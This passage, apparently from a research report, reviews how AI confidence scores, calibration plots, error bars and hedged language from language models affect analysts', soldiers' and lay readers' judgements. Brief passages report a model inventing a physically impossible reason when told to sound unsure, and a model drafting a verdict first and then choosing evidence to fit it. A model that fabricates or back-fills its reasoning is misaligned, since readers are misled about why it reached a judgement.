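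Suppose that half of the 300 detections scored 0.7 came from clear photographs and half from hazy ones. The tool might be right on 135 of the clear ones and 75 of the hazy ones. The total would be 210 out of 300, or 70%, which is exactly on the diagonal, but a detection would have a 90% chance of being right in a clear photograph and a 50% chance in a hazy one. Because the plot averages the two groups, a specialist who can see the haze has information that the plot doesn't show.

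The points also look the same regardless of how many detections they represent. Eight correct out of ten would put a point in the same place as 400 correct out of 500, although the smaller test is much weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues measured their model's calibration on 50 images in ten groups, an average of five images per group.

Developers can deal with this by printing the number of cases beside each point, as some of the plots in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, do. They can also add consistency bars, which *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) discusses. These show how far a point could stray from the diagonal by chance if the tool were perfectly calibrated. Such a tool would almost always get between seven and ten right out of ten detections scored 0.9, so getting eight right is no cause for concern. It would usually get between 437 and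 463 right out of 500, so getting only 400 right is cause for concern.

The same paper notes that an ordinary calibration plot shows only part of how a model with many classes behaves. The launcher plot could lie exactly on the diagonal while the tool's fuel-truck scores were far too high. Researchers can draw a full diagram for up to four classes, but with more than four they have to choose which aspects to plot.

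A calibration plot also cannot show how the tool will perform on new data. Cloud, a new sensor or a change in how common launchers are can make the scores wrong without changing the plot. A note beside the plot on where the test images came from, when they were taken and what share contained launchers would give an analyst some chance of spotting the problem.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how intelligence analysts read calibration plots. *Calibrate* (2022) reports the closest user study, in which data scientists thought aloud while using an interactive tool for building these plots. Data scientists already know what the diagonal means, so the study is a poor guide to how an all-source analyst who has never seen a calibration plot would read one.

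Interviews with clinicians suggest the analyst may prefer something simpler. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians said technical performance measures did not always mean much to them without context. Some wanted measures closer to clinical outcomes, and both clinicians and AI experts thought false positives and false negatives would be more familiar. The equivalent for the launcher tool is a sentence such as "of 500 detections scored 0.9 in testing, 100 were wrong." It gives the most important point on the plot and the number of cases behind it.

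### Error bars and confidence bands

An error bar shows a range of values as a line through an estimate, and a confidence band shows a range around an estimate, often as a shaded area. Readers need to know what the range covers, which the drawing does not show.

Suppose an image tool counts the trucks at a depot every day for 100 days. The average is 40 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily counts vary, is 12. An analyst could draw either of two ranges:

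95% confidence interval for the average: 40 ± 1.96 × 12/√100, or about 38 to 42

95% prediction interval for one day: 40 ± 1.96 × 12, or about 16 to 64

The first range shows how precisely the analyst knows the average, and it gets narrower with more days of data. The second shows how far one day's count may be from the average, and more data will not shrink it much. An officer who wants to know how many trucks will be there tomorrow needs the second range. If the officer sees only the first, a day with 60 trucks will look like a sign of mobilisation when it may just be an ordinary busy day.

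*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested what happens when people see one range or the other. It analysed answers from 1,743 members of the public recruited online. Participants imagined a contest in which the player who slid a boulder furthest won 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

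People who saw 95% confidence intervals thought the item on offer would win 86% of the time, while those who saw 95% prediction intervals said 67%. The first group would also pay more for it, an average of 80 Ice Dollars against 50. Its expected benefit was only 17.5 Ice Dollars. Captions that described both kinds of interval narrowed the gap in price to 72 against 54.

Training does not seem to prevent the mistake. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran similar experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These experts also overestimated the effects of treatments when a graph showed only the uncertainty in the average. Their estimates were more accurate when the graph also showed how much individual outcomes varied.

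Published researchers have trouble with error bars even in their own field. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) tested 473 researchers who had published articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine. They adjusted a graph until they thought the difference between two averages was just large enough to be statistically significant. Many had severe misconceptions, and they did not adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard error bars, which are about half as long. Journals make this worse by using error bars for different measures. In a review that Hofman and colleagues cite, 49% of the error bars in one journal's 2012 articles showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation.

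The same confusion could affect a band around an AI tool's accuracy. A developer could report from the test of 500 detections that the tool is right 80% of the time at a score of 0.9, with a band from 76% to 83%. The narrow band means that the testers know the error rate well, but about one in five such detections will still be wrong. A minister might misread it as meaning that there is little doubt about the vehicle in question.

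None of these studies tested intelligence analysts. But data scientists and published researchers made these mistakes despite working with statistics regularly, so analysts probably make some of them too.

### Dots and animations

Instead of error bars, a display can show possible outcomes directly. A quantile dotplot does this with a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equally likely outcome. For the depot, an analyst could draw 20 dots along a scale of truck counts. If three dots lay above 52, the reader could count them and put the chance of more than 52 trucks tomorrow at about three in 20, or 15%. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animated version that shows one possible outcome per frame.

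Hofman and colleagues tested animation in a second experiment. The animation ran at 2.5 frames a second, and each frame showed one slide of each boulder. Readers who saw it gave estimates about as good as those of readers who saw prediction intervals, which show the same quantity in a still graph. Both groups did much better than readers who saw confidence intervals, and both were roughly right on average when the special boulder's true chance of winning was 76%. Choosing the right quantity to show therefore probably matters more than animating it.

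*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared intervals, animations, density curves and quantile dotplots, each with and without a marker for the average. Adding the marker slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. When averages stand out, readers may judge an effect by the distance between the two markers and overlook how much the two sets of outcomes overlap.

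Animation also takes time to watch. A specialist with 3.6 seconds per decision would see nine frames at the speed Hofman and colleagues used, too few to reliably tell a 70% chance from a 90% chance. A review by Australia's defence research agency, DST Group, found that animated displays were generally less effective than static symbols in decision tasks.

### Line darkness and thickness

Intelligence analysts often draw network charts, in which lines connect people, places or organisations, so showing uncertainty in the lines themselves would be convenient. Dhami and colleagues tested this with the 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets whose readings of the Yardstick's terms appeared earlier. They saw the chart of 12 possible insurgents in three versions. One labelled the lines with words, one varied their darkness from white to black, and one varied their thickness. Participants received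 no key to the lines.

Most people took darker and thicker lines to mean higher probability, but 19% read darkness the opposite way, and 7% did so with thickness. An analyst who reads a chart backwards would treat the least likely suspects as the most likely, so charts that show probability by darkness or thickness need a key.

The researchers also measured how closely each person's estimates followed the intended probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

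| | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity to the intended probability | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Same answer when a link appeared twice | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Words did significantly better than line thickness on both measures, but not significantly better than line darkness. The comparison favors the lines because the researchers ignored direction when they scored them. A person who read the whole darkness chart backwards could still get a high score.

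Readers disagreed widely in every format. Their estimates for "remote chance", which the UK scale puts at no more than about 5%, ranged from 5% to 65%. This spread did not differ significantly between words and lines. The experiment gives services little reason to replace words with shading. It had no numerical version, so it can't show how either compares with a percentage on each link.

Dhami and colleagues suggest that written assessments could emphasise probability words by varying their darkness or thickness. They did not test this, and they cite an earlier study in which combining visual cues with words was not particularly helpful.

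### Displays for identifying targets

Shading and symbols have a longer history in military displays, where operators have to identify an aircraft or vehicle from poor sensor data. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, cite an experiment in which degraded or blended icons improved performance on a radar identification task. The DST Group review, however, describes a target identification task in which people did worse when the display added written confidence information to a symbol that already showed the uncertainty, possibly because they had too much to take in.

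*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) is more relevant to intelligence work because it tested experienced operators. It divided 22 air traffic operators into two groups for an air defence exercise. One group's display used line thickness to show the accuracy of the sensor data, semi-transparent circles around uncertain positions, and a number from 0 to 1 for the quality of each track. The other group saw no uncertainty information.

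The group with the uncertainty display needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. These operators also labelled more objects hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. The paper suggests that when safety is at stake, experts who see uncertainty assume the worst. The display had no significant effect on correct identifications, misses, false alarms or the operators' stated confidence. With about 11 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

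Soldiers in a more recent experiment also became more willing to call a target hostile. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, put US soldiers in a virtual street where a figure in camouflage walked towards them. The soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to decide whether the figure was a friend or an enemy. Sometimes they saw only a box around the figure. At other times they also saw a simulated AI threat estimate, shown as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. Eight filled dots meant roughly an 80% chance that the figure was an enemy.

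Data from 29 soldiers provided little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, but this caution disappeared with both displays when the figure started far away. For distant figures in unmixed camouflage, an estimated 18% of "enemy" calls were wrong with the box alone and 33% with the dots. The ranges around these estimates overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The apparent increase is still worrying because each of these mistakes means treating a friendly soldier as an enemy.

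Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the AI more when they could not see well. The researchers had designed the AI's estimate to become more accurate as the figure approached, so the extra trust at a distance was misplaced.

Both experiments fit the idea that an uncertainty display can move a person's threshold for calling something hostile without improving their ability to tell friend from enemy. Whether that shift is good depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms, so a service testing a display would need to count the two separately.

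### Doubtful words in transcripts

*Confides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for intelligence analysts that marks uncertainty on the words of a speech transcript. The system sends audio to Amazon's transcription service, which returns a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each word. The system then underlines the words, using a fainter line for a lower score. An analyst can hover over a word to see its score, listen to the recording and correct the text. A strip at the top shows each segment of the conversation as a rectangle, which is more transparent when the average score of its words is lower.

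The developers worked with a US laboratory that connects the Defense Department's intelligence community with universities. They interviewed a defence language specialist for an hour, and defence analysts then attended regular feedback meetings throughout 2023. The analysts therefore influenced the design, but nobody measured whether the design helped them find errors or made them trust high-scoring words too much. Ha and colleagues leave user studies to future work and note that earlier research on highlighting possible transcription errors was inconclusive.

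The evidence is a demonstration on President Nixon's secret White House recordings, in which an imagined analyst looks for information about two pandas that China gave the United States. The word "pandas" has a score of 52% in a segment whose average is 80%. The recording shows that "pan" and "panther" in the same segment should also be "pandas". The underlining works here, but the rectangle for the whole segment would look fairly solid. In an intercepted call, an average could similarly hide doubt about the name of a town.

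The demonstration also shows the limits of word scores. The names of four cities known for their zoos have scores between 93% and 100%, so the tool has probably transcribed them correctly. The analyst checks the recording anyway because the grammar looks wrong, and learns that the pandas will go to the National Zoo in Washington instead. Earlier, the analyst accepts 1 April as the pandas' arrival date without listening, because "April 1st" has a score of 100%. That score reflects only how likely it is that the speaker said those words, not whether the speaker was right or whether the date referred to the pandas' arrival.

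Amazon does not disclose how it calculates the scores, and Ha and colleagues warn that users should treat them only as a guide to possible flaws. Before relying on faint underlines to decide which passages to check, an intelligence service could have linguists transcribe a sample of its own recordings and count how many of the tool's mistakes had high scores.

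## When a language model states its own confidence

A linguist can check a transcription score against the recording, but no recording exists for the new text a language model writes, such as an answer to an analyst's question or a draft assessment. The text may express confidence with a percentage or a word such as "likely", or it may show no sign of doubt. Developers have three main ways to get a confidence score for it. They can read the probabilities the model calculates as it writes, compare its answers when they repeat the question, or ask the model how sure it is.

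### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Each probability measures how well a token continues the text so far, given what the model learned in training.

Reading a model's confidence from its token probabilities works best when the answer is a single token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two older models from OpenAI and Google. They read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. Both models tended to be overconfident, but right answers usually had higher scores than wrong ones.

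Longer answers are harder to score. Suppose an analyst gives a model several reports about the border site and asks what the vehicle is. For simplicity, assume the model can write only three sentences.

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is a fuel truck. | 0.40 |
| The vehicle is a launcher. | 0.35 |
| It is a missile launcher. | 0.25 |

The most probable sentence describes the vehicle as a fuel truck, but the two sentences that describe it as a launcher have a total probability of 0.60, so "launcher" is the more probable claim. Length also distorts the figures, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, its probability is about 0.36, whether or not it is true.

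Even the 0.60 depends on the model's training and on the reports the analyst supplied, so it is not the chance that there is a launcher at the site. If all of those reports repeat one mistaken source, the model may give "launcher" a probability close to 1.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model might write too many different sentences to list, so a developer can ask it the same question 20 times, sampling tokens according to their probabilities, and group the answers by meaning. In the example, about 12 of the 20 answers would be "launcher". Steyvers and colleagues cite Farquhar and others, who detect made-up answers by calculating the entropy across such groups.

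Agreement measures how consistent the model is. When a model makes up a name or a date, the detail often changes from one answer to the next, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the 20 answers come from one model and one set of reports and can all contain the same mistake. The networks in the earlier example had the same problem, since none had been trained on the neighbouring army's truck. The figure also depends on the developer's settings. If the model always picks the most probable token, nearly all the answers will match, even when another token was almost as probable.

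### The model's own statement

A developer can also ask the model for a percentage. The model generates a figure such as "80%" token by token, like the rest of its answer. It doesn't calculate the figure from how often such answers have been right, although training can bring the stated percentage closer to the actual rate. The earlier studies that Steyvers and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, well-designed prompts produced calibrated percentages for short answers. In another, stated confidence was less accurate than probabilities read directly from the model.

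Some developers combine two methods by asking the model whether its own answer is true or false and reading the probability it assigns to the token "true". Steyvers and colleagues did this with trivia questions and a small version of GPT-4o. The scores were somewhat too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the multiple-choice scores.

These models are several generations old, and calibration can change each time a developer retrains a model, so an intelligence service would have to test its current tool itself. Calibration is also easier to check on exam and trivia questions because their answers are already known. When a model gives an 80% chance of an invasion next year, the service has to wait to see whether it happens, and it would need the outcomes of many such forecasts to check the model's calibration.

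### Answering without knowing

A model can also decline to answer, and some models do so far more often than others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

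In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The formula behind the 59% leaves out every question a model gets right, so the figure does not mean that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, got more questions right. To know how far to trust an answer, an analyst needs the share of a model's answers that are correct. An analyst can calculate this for some models because the firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table gives approximate results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model.

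| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about a quarter of its full answers were wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten of Gemini 4 Carbon's. An analyst with time to check every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but one who has to use the answers unchecked would be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon.

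The test measures recall of facts, so its figures may not hold for a tool that searches an intelligence service's own reports. The figures also don't show how sure the wrong answers sounded.

Different tests can give very different hallucination rates for the same model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its figure for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, from 4.2% to 2% on the day of its launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51%. An intelligence service that reads "2% hallucination rate" in a vendor's brochure should ask what the vendor counted as a hallucination and what total it divided that count by.

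### What readers make of the answers

Readers usually see a model's answer without a confidence score. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge an answer from the text alone. Their 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions paired with a model's answers. In the first set of experiments, the answers came with the model's normal explanations, and participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

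The table compares their estimates with the models' own scores. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's score | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

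The models' scores therefore contained information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions with a wide spread of scores, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and people used to better performance would guess too high. But that would not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

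Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better at judging the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some participants saw no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People had more confidence in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and still more in those with long ones. The extra text did not help them spot mistakes. On the scale used in the table, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference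 that could easily be due to chance.

An intelligence assessment is much longer than 115 words, and its readers expect detailed reasoning. If the effect holds for these readers, a model could make a weak judgement more convincing just by writing more about it.

### Stated certainty and explanations

A developer could show readers the model's score and explain it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people recruited online, who each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage calculated from its token probabilities. One group also read an explanation of what had raised or lowered the certainty, another also read reasons for the verdict, and the rest saw only the verdict and percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used. Participants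 then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

The model's stated certainty affected both people's confidence in their own decisions and how often they used the verdict. The type of explanation had no significant effect on either, and average confidence was between 5.7 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale in all three groups.

| | Certainty above 50% | Certainty below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Used the model's verdict | 63% | 47% |
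| Average confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.6 |

In this experiment, the researchers balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones, which meant the percentage did not indicate whether a verdict was right. Participants did not know this, and in ordinary use a higher score would usually be a reason to trust an answer more. But people would presumably respond the same way to a badly calibrated tool. The experiment used only eight claims, so some of the difference may also come from the claims themselves.

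Participants still used 73% of the correct verdicts and only 36% of the incorrect ones. This was probably mostly because of the documents, which participants said they used in 68% of their decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty percentage. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that read explanations. Explanations may therefore save people time but lead them to check less.

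The certainty percentage was also easy to misread. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, the display showed "False" with a certainty of 31%. That figure came from the entropy of the model's probabilities for three labels ("true", "false" and "not enough information"). It could not have been the probability of "false", the model's top label, because the most probable of three labels must have a probability of at least 33%. If certainty means 1 minus the entropy as a share of its maximum, probabilities of 0.70 for "false" and 0.24 and 0.06 for the other labels would give 31%. A reader could reasonably conclude from the display that the claim had a 69% chance of being true, even if the model had given "false" a probability of 70%.

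### "Likely" in a model's vocabulary

Assessments usually express confidence in a word, and a language model may not use that word as the official scales define it. The model's training text probably includes weather forecasts, journalism and declassified assessments, whose writers use "likely" and "unlikely" in different ways. The US and UK scales also differ, so an instruction to use estimative language should name the scale.

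A tester could collect judgements in which the model wrote "likely" and count how many turned out to be true. This would be more useful than asking the model what probability the word stands for and comparing its answer with the official range or with analysts' answers. A good result on that comparison would prove little, because the scales are public and the model can repeat them, much as the readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment could copy the range in brackets. A model could define "likely" correctly and still use it for judgements that come true 40% of the time.

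Grammar also affects how readers interpret stated confidence. Chatbots often describe their own uncertainty, as in "I am not sure that the vehicle is a launcher", while assessments use an impersonal form, such as "it is unlikely that the vehicle is a launcher". Dreslin and Baweja cite research in which people's reading of first-person phrases such as "I am certain" depended on the speaker's expertise. The impersonal form does not identify who or what made the judgement, and readers of an official assessment will probably assume that it was an analyst.

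### A drafted assessment

Suppose a drafting tool reads the imagery report and the intercepted call and writes: "It is highly likely that the country has moved missiles towards the border. We have moderate confidence in this judgement." An analyst who wrote this under the UK rules would have settled on a probability and separately rated the basis for it with PHIA's evaluation tool. The model may have written it because sentences like this often follow reports like these in its training text.

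The judgement could still be right, but the wording doesn't show which process produced it. The draft uses a standard probability term and puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, so it could pass the kind of automated check the CIA plans. An editor who knows that trained colleagues write "highly likely" only after some argument may trust the model's phrase just as much.

The editor could ask the model for its reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the phrase. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from those that are faithful to how the model reached its output. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give users unwarranted confidence.

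A language model told to express doubt can give a false reason for it. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' physics questions, a moving cart hits another cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When the researchers instructed it to say that it was not sure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

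Steyvers and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that once a model has written an answer, it tends to continue with text that makes the answer look right. Assessments usually open with their key judgements, so a tool that drafts from top to bottom could write "highly likely" in the first paragraph and then select evidence to match. Analysts who write down their own estimate before opening the draft would at least have something to compare with the tool's estimate.

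### Can developers teach models to hedge better?

Developers can train models to guess less, and recent models have improved a lot. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on its test. By October 2026 the top net score was 54, on a version without the questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, which means it declined to answer almost every time it would otherwise have been wrong.

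Declining to answer is a different skill from choosing the right probability. When a question is factual, a model can either produce the answer or not. But most assessments concern things that nobody can be sure of, such as whether a government will attack, and a minister who asks needs more than "I don't know". A model with a very low hallucination rate could therefore still write "highly likely" too often.

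Some evidence suggests that hedging helps readers more when it matches the model's confidence score. In their second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues showed people confident and doubtful versions of the answers regardless of the model's score. They then simulated a tool that matches its words to its score by keeping only the responses where the two agreed, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied a low score. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the normal explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They were generally still less well calibrated than the model's own scores.

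People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because people rarely knew enough to correct a doubtful answer. An all-source analyst might do better, since an analyst warned that a sentence is doubtful can check the original reports.

This approach needs a good score to match the words to. To get one, a service would need access to the model's token probabilities, or enough computing power to repeat each question many times. Telling a model to be more cautious is easier, but GPT-3.5 then hedged even when its answer was right. If a tool hedges every sentence, the analyst can't use the hedges to decide which sentences to check.

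A service could test any of these remedies on past questions whose outcomes it knows, as long as the events happened after the model's training data ends. The tool would draft a judgement on each question from the reports available at the time. If only 62 of 100 judgements marked "highly likely" came true, editors would know to change the phrase to "likely" or send the tool back to its developers.

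## Whether showing confidence improves decisions

Testing a tool on past cases can show whether its confidence scores are trustworthy, but not whether seeing them improves people's decisions. To test this, researchers usually have people answer a question alone, show them an AI system's answer with or without a confidence score, and let them answer again. They can then measure how accurate the final answers are, how much people rely on the AI, and how sure people say they are. Showing a score often changes people's reliance or stated confidence without improving their accuracy.

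Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and they worked on puzzles, photographs and census records. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how such studies measure reliance, lists far more studies of paid online workers than of a system's actual users.

### Following the score without doing better

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each characteristic earned that much. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40, with feedback after each one. The AI model's confidence scores on the 40 cases were spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

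Showing confidence scores changed people's reliance on the model in the right direction. When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score chose its prediction much more often than people who did not. Below 60%, they seemed to choose it slightly less often. Without scores, reliance was about the same at every level of confidence. The pattern held even when people had to hand the decision to the model without seeing its prediction.

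Yet final answers were no more accurate with confidence scores than without them. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues found that the same cases were hard for both the model and the participants, and that people were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. So when people rejected a doubtful prediction, they usually replaced it with a worse one. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so their extra trust in it changed few answers.

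The researchers also withheld marital status, the most useful fact, from the model to give some participants an advantage over it. This made little difference, perhaps because the model's accuracy in testing fell only from 84% to 83%.

### When a score can add something

The same average accuracies could have produced a different result. Suppose an image tool is right 75% of the time and two specialists are each right 65% of the time. Half of the tool's outputs score 0.9, half score 0.6, and both scores are well calibrated.

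| | Right when the tool scores 0.9 | Right when the tool scores 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Specialist A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Specialist B | 55% | 75% | 65% |

Specialist A has trouble with the same images as the tool, so A does best by accepting every output, which gives an accuracy of 75%. Seeing the score cannot raise that accuracy. If A treats a score of 0.6 as a reason to use their own judgement, their accuracy falls to 70%.

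Specialist B is more accurate than the tool on images it scores at 0.6, perhaps because B knows the sites. B would be right 82.5% of the time by following the tool on images scored 0.9 and their own judgement on those scored 0.6. But if B wrongly believes the tool is more accurate on the low-scoring images too, they will accept all of its answers and be right only 75% of the time.

A confidence score can therefore help a person choose between their own answer and the tool's if it separates cases where the tool is better from cases where the person is better, and if the person can tell which is which. A score might also help people direct extra checks to doubtful cases, but most of these experiments could not detect that benefit because participants had nothing further to check.

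### Showing or hiding the score

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 participants sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and knife. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers that differed in accuracy. About half saw the classifier's confidence in each category as a shade of green, darker for higher confidence, while the others saw only its top choice.

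| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as accurate | No significant effect | +41% |
| More accurate | +14% | −30% |

If people were right 70% of the time without the display, these changes would take them to about 64% with the worst classifier and 73% with the best. The display made people change their answers more often when they had the worst classifier. That classifier's confidence scores were also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that they misled people, but the experiment could not separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which may explain some of the switching.

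A score may also be more useful for some tasks than for others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of help in a study of science and engineering students. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time.

In one experiment, 100 students had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Those without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the group that saw a probability for every option did best. But the differences between these four groups could easily be due to chance, and students would have got 60% right by accepting every AI answer.

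The students seem not to have used all the information in the probabilities. The researchers later applied a simple rule to the same group's answers. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its top option led the second by a set margin, and otherwise kept the student's. With this rule, 69.5% of answers were correct. The researchers treat this figure only as a benchmark because they did not test the rule on new people.

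In another experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| Help | Accuracy | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

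Students who saw probabilities corrected slightly more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only its answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers. They would have done better by copying the AI every time, even though they rated their trust in it at 4 out of 5 on average. The model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities did little to help students tell which answers were wrong.

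The AI's explanations worked much better on the LSAT questions than on the visual task. In the earlier trivia and exam experiments, longer explanations only made people more confident. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so readers can check an explanation against the text. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that written explanations suit a written task better than a visual one. They could not isolate the cause because the two experiments used different models as well as different tasks.

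### Right and wrong labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to AI advice when its stated confidence does or does not match whether the answer is correct. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system. Each piece of advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The system was correct on ten of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study answered correctly about 26% of the time without help.

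Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with what the researchers called calibrated confidence, but by only 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated confidence. The researchers also measured reliance and perceived usefulness.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
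| Over-reliance | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Under-reliance | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

Appropriate reliance is roughly the share of cases where people responded well to the advice. The next two rows are odds ratios. Over-reliance compares how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Under-reliance compares how often people with a wrong answer ignored right advice with how often they corrected themselves. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the good response.

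"Calibrated" has an unusual meaning in this study. Advice counted as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven puzzles). Advice on the other five puzzles had medium confidence. A tool that is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong on about ten of every 100 boxes it scores at 0.9, and those ten would count as miscalibrated here.

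People therefore gained 20 points when the labels always pointed the right way and 2 points when they always pointed the wrong way. The study does not show how much they would gain from an ordinary tool, which produces both kinds of label.

The table also reports several results twice. When advice is wrong, "miscalibrated" means "high confidence", so over-reliance is 0.46 in both columns. The main finding is that people follow high-confidence advice and ignore low-confidence advice, whether or not it is right.

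Every participant saw both kinds of advice, so nobody worked with a consistently good or bad tool. The puzzles always came in the same order with the same advice, and differences in puzzle difficulty may explain part of the result. No group saw advice without a label.

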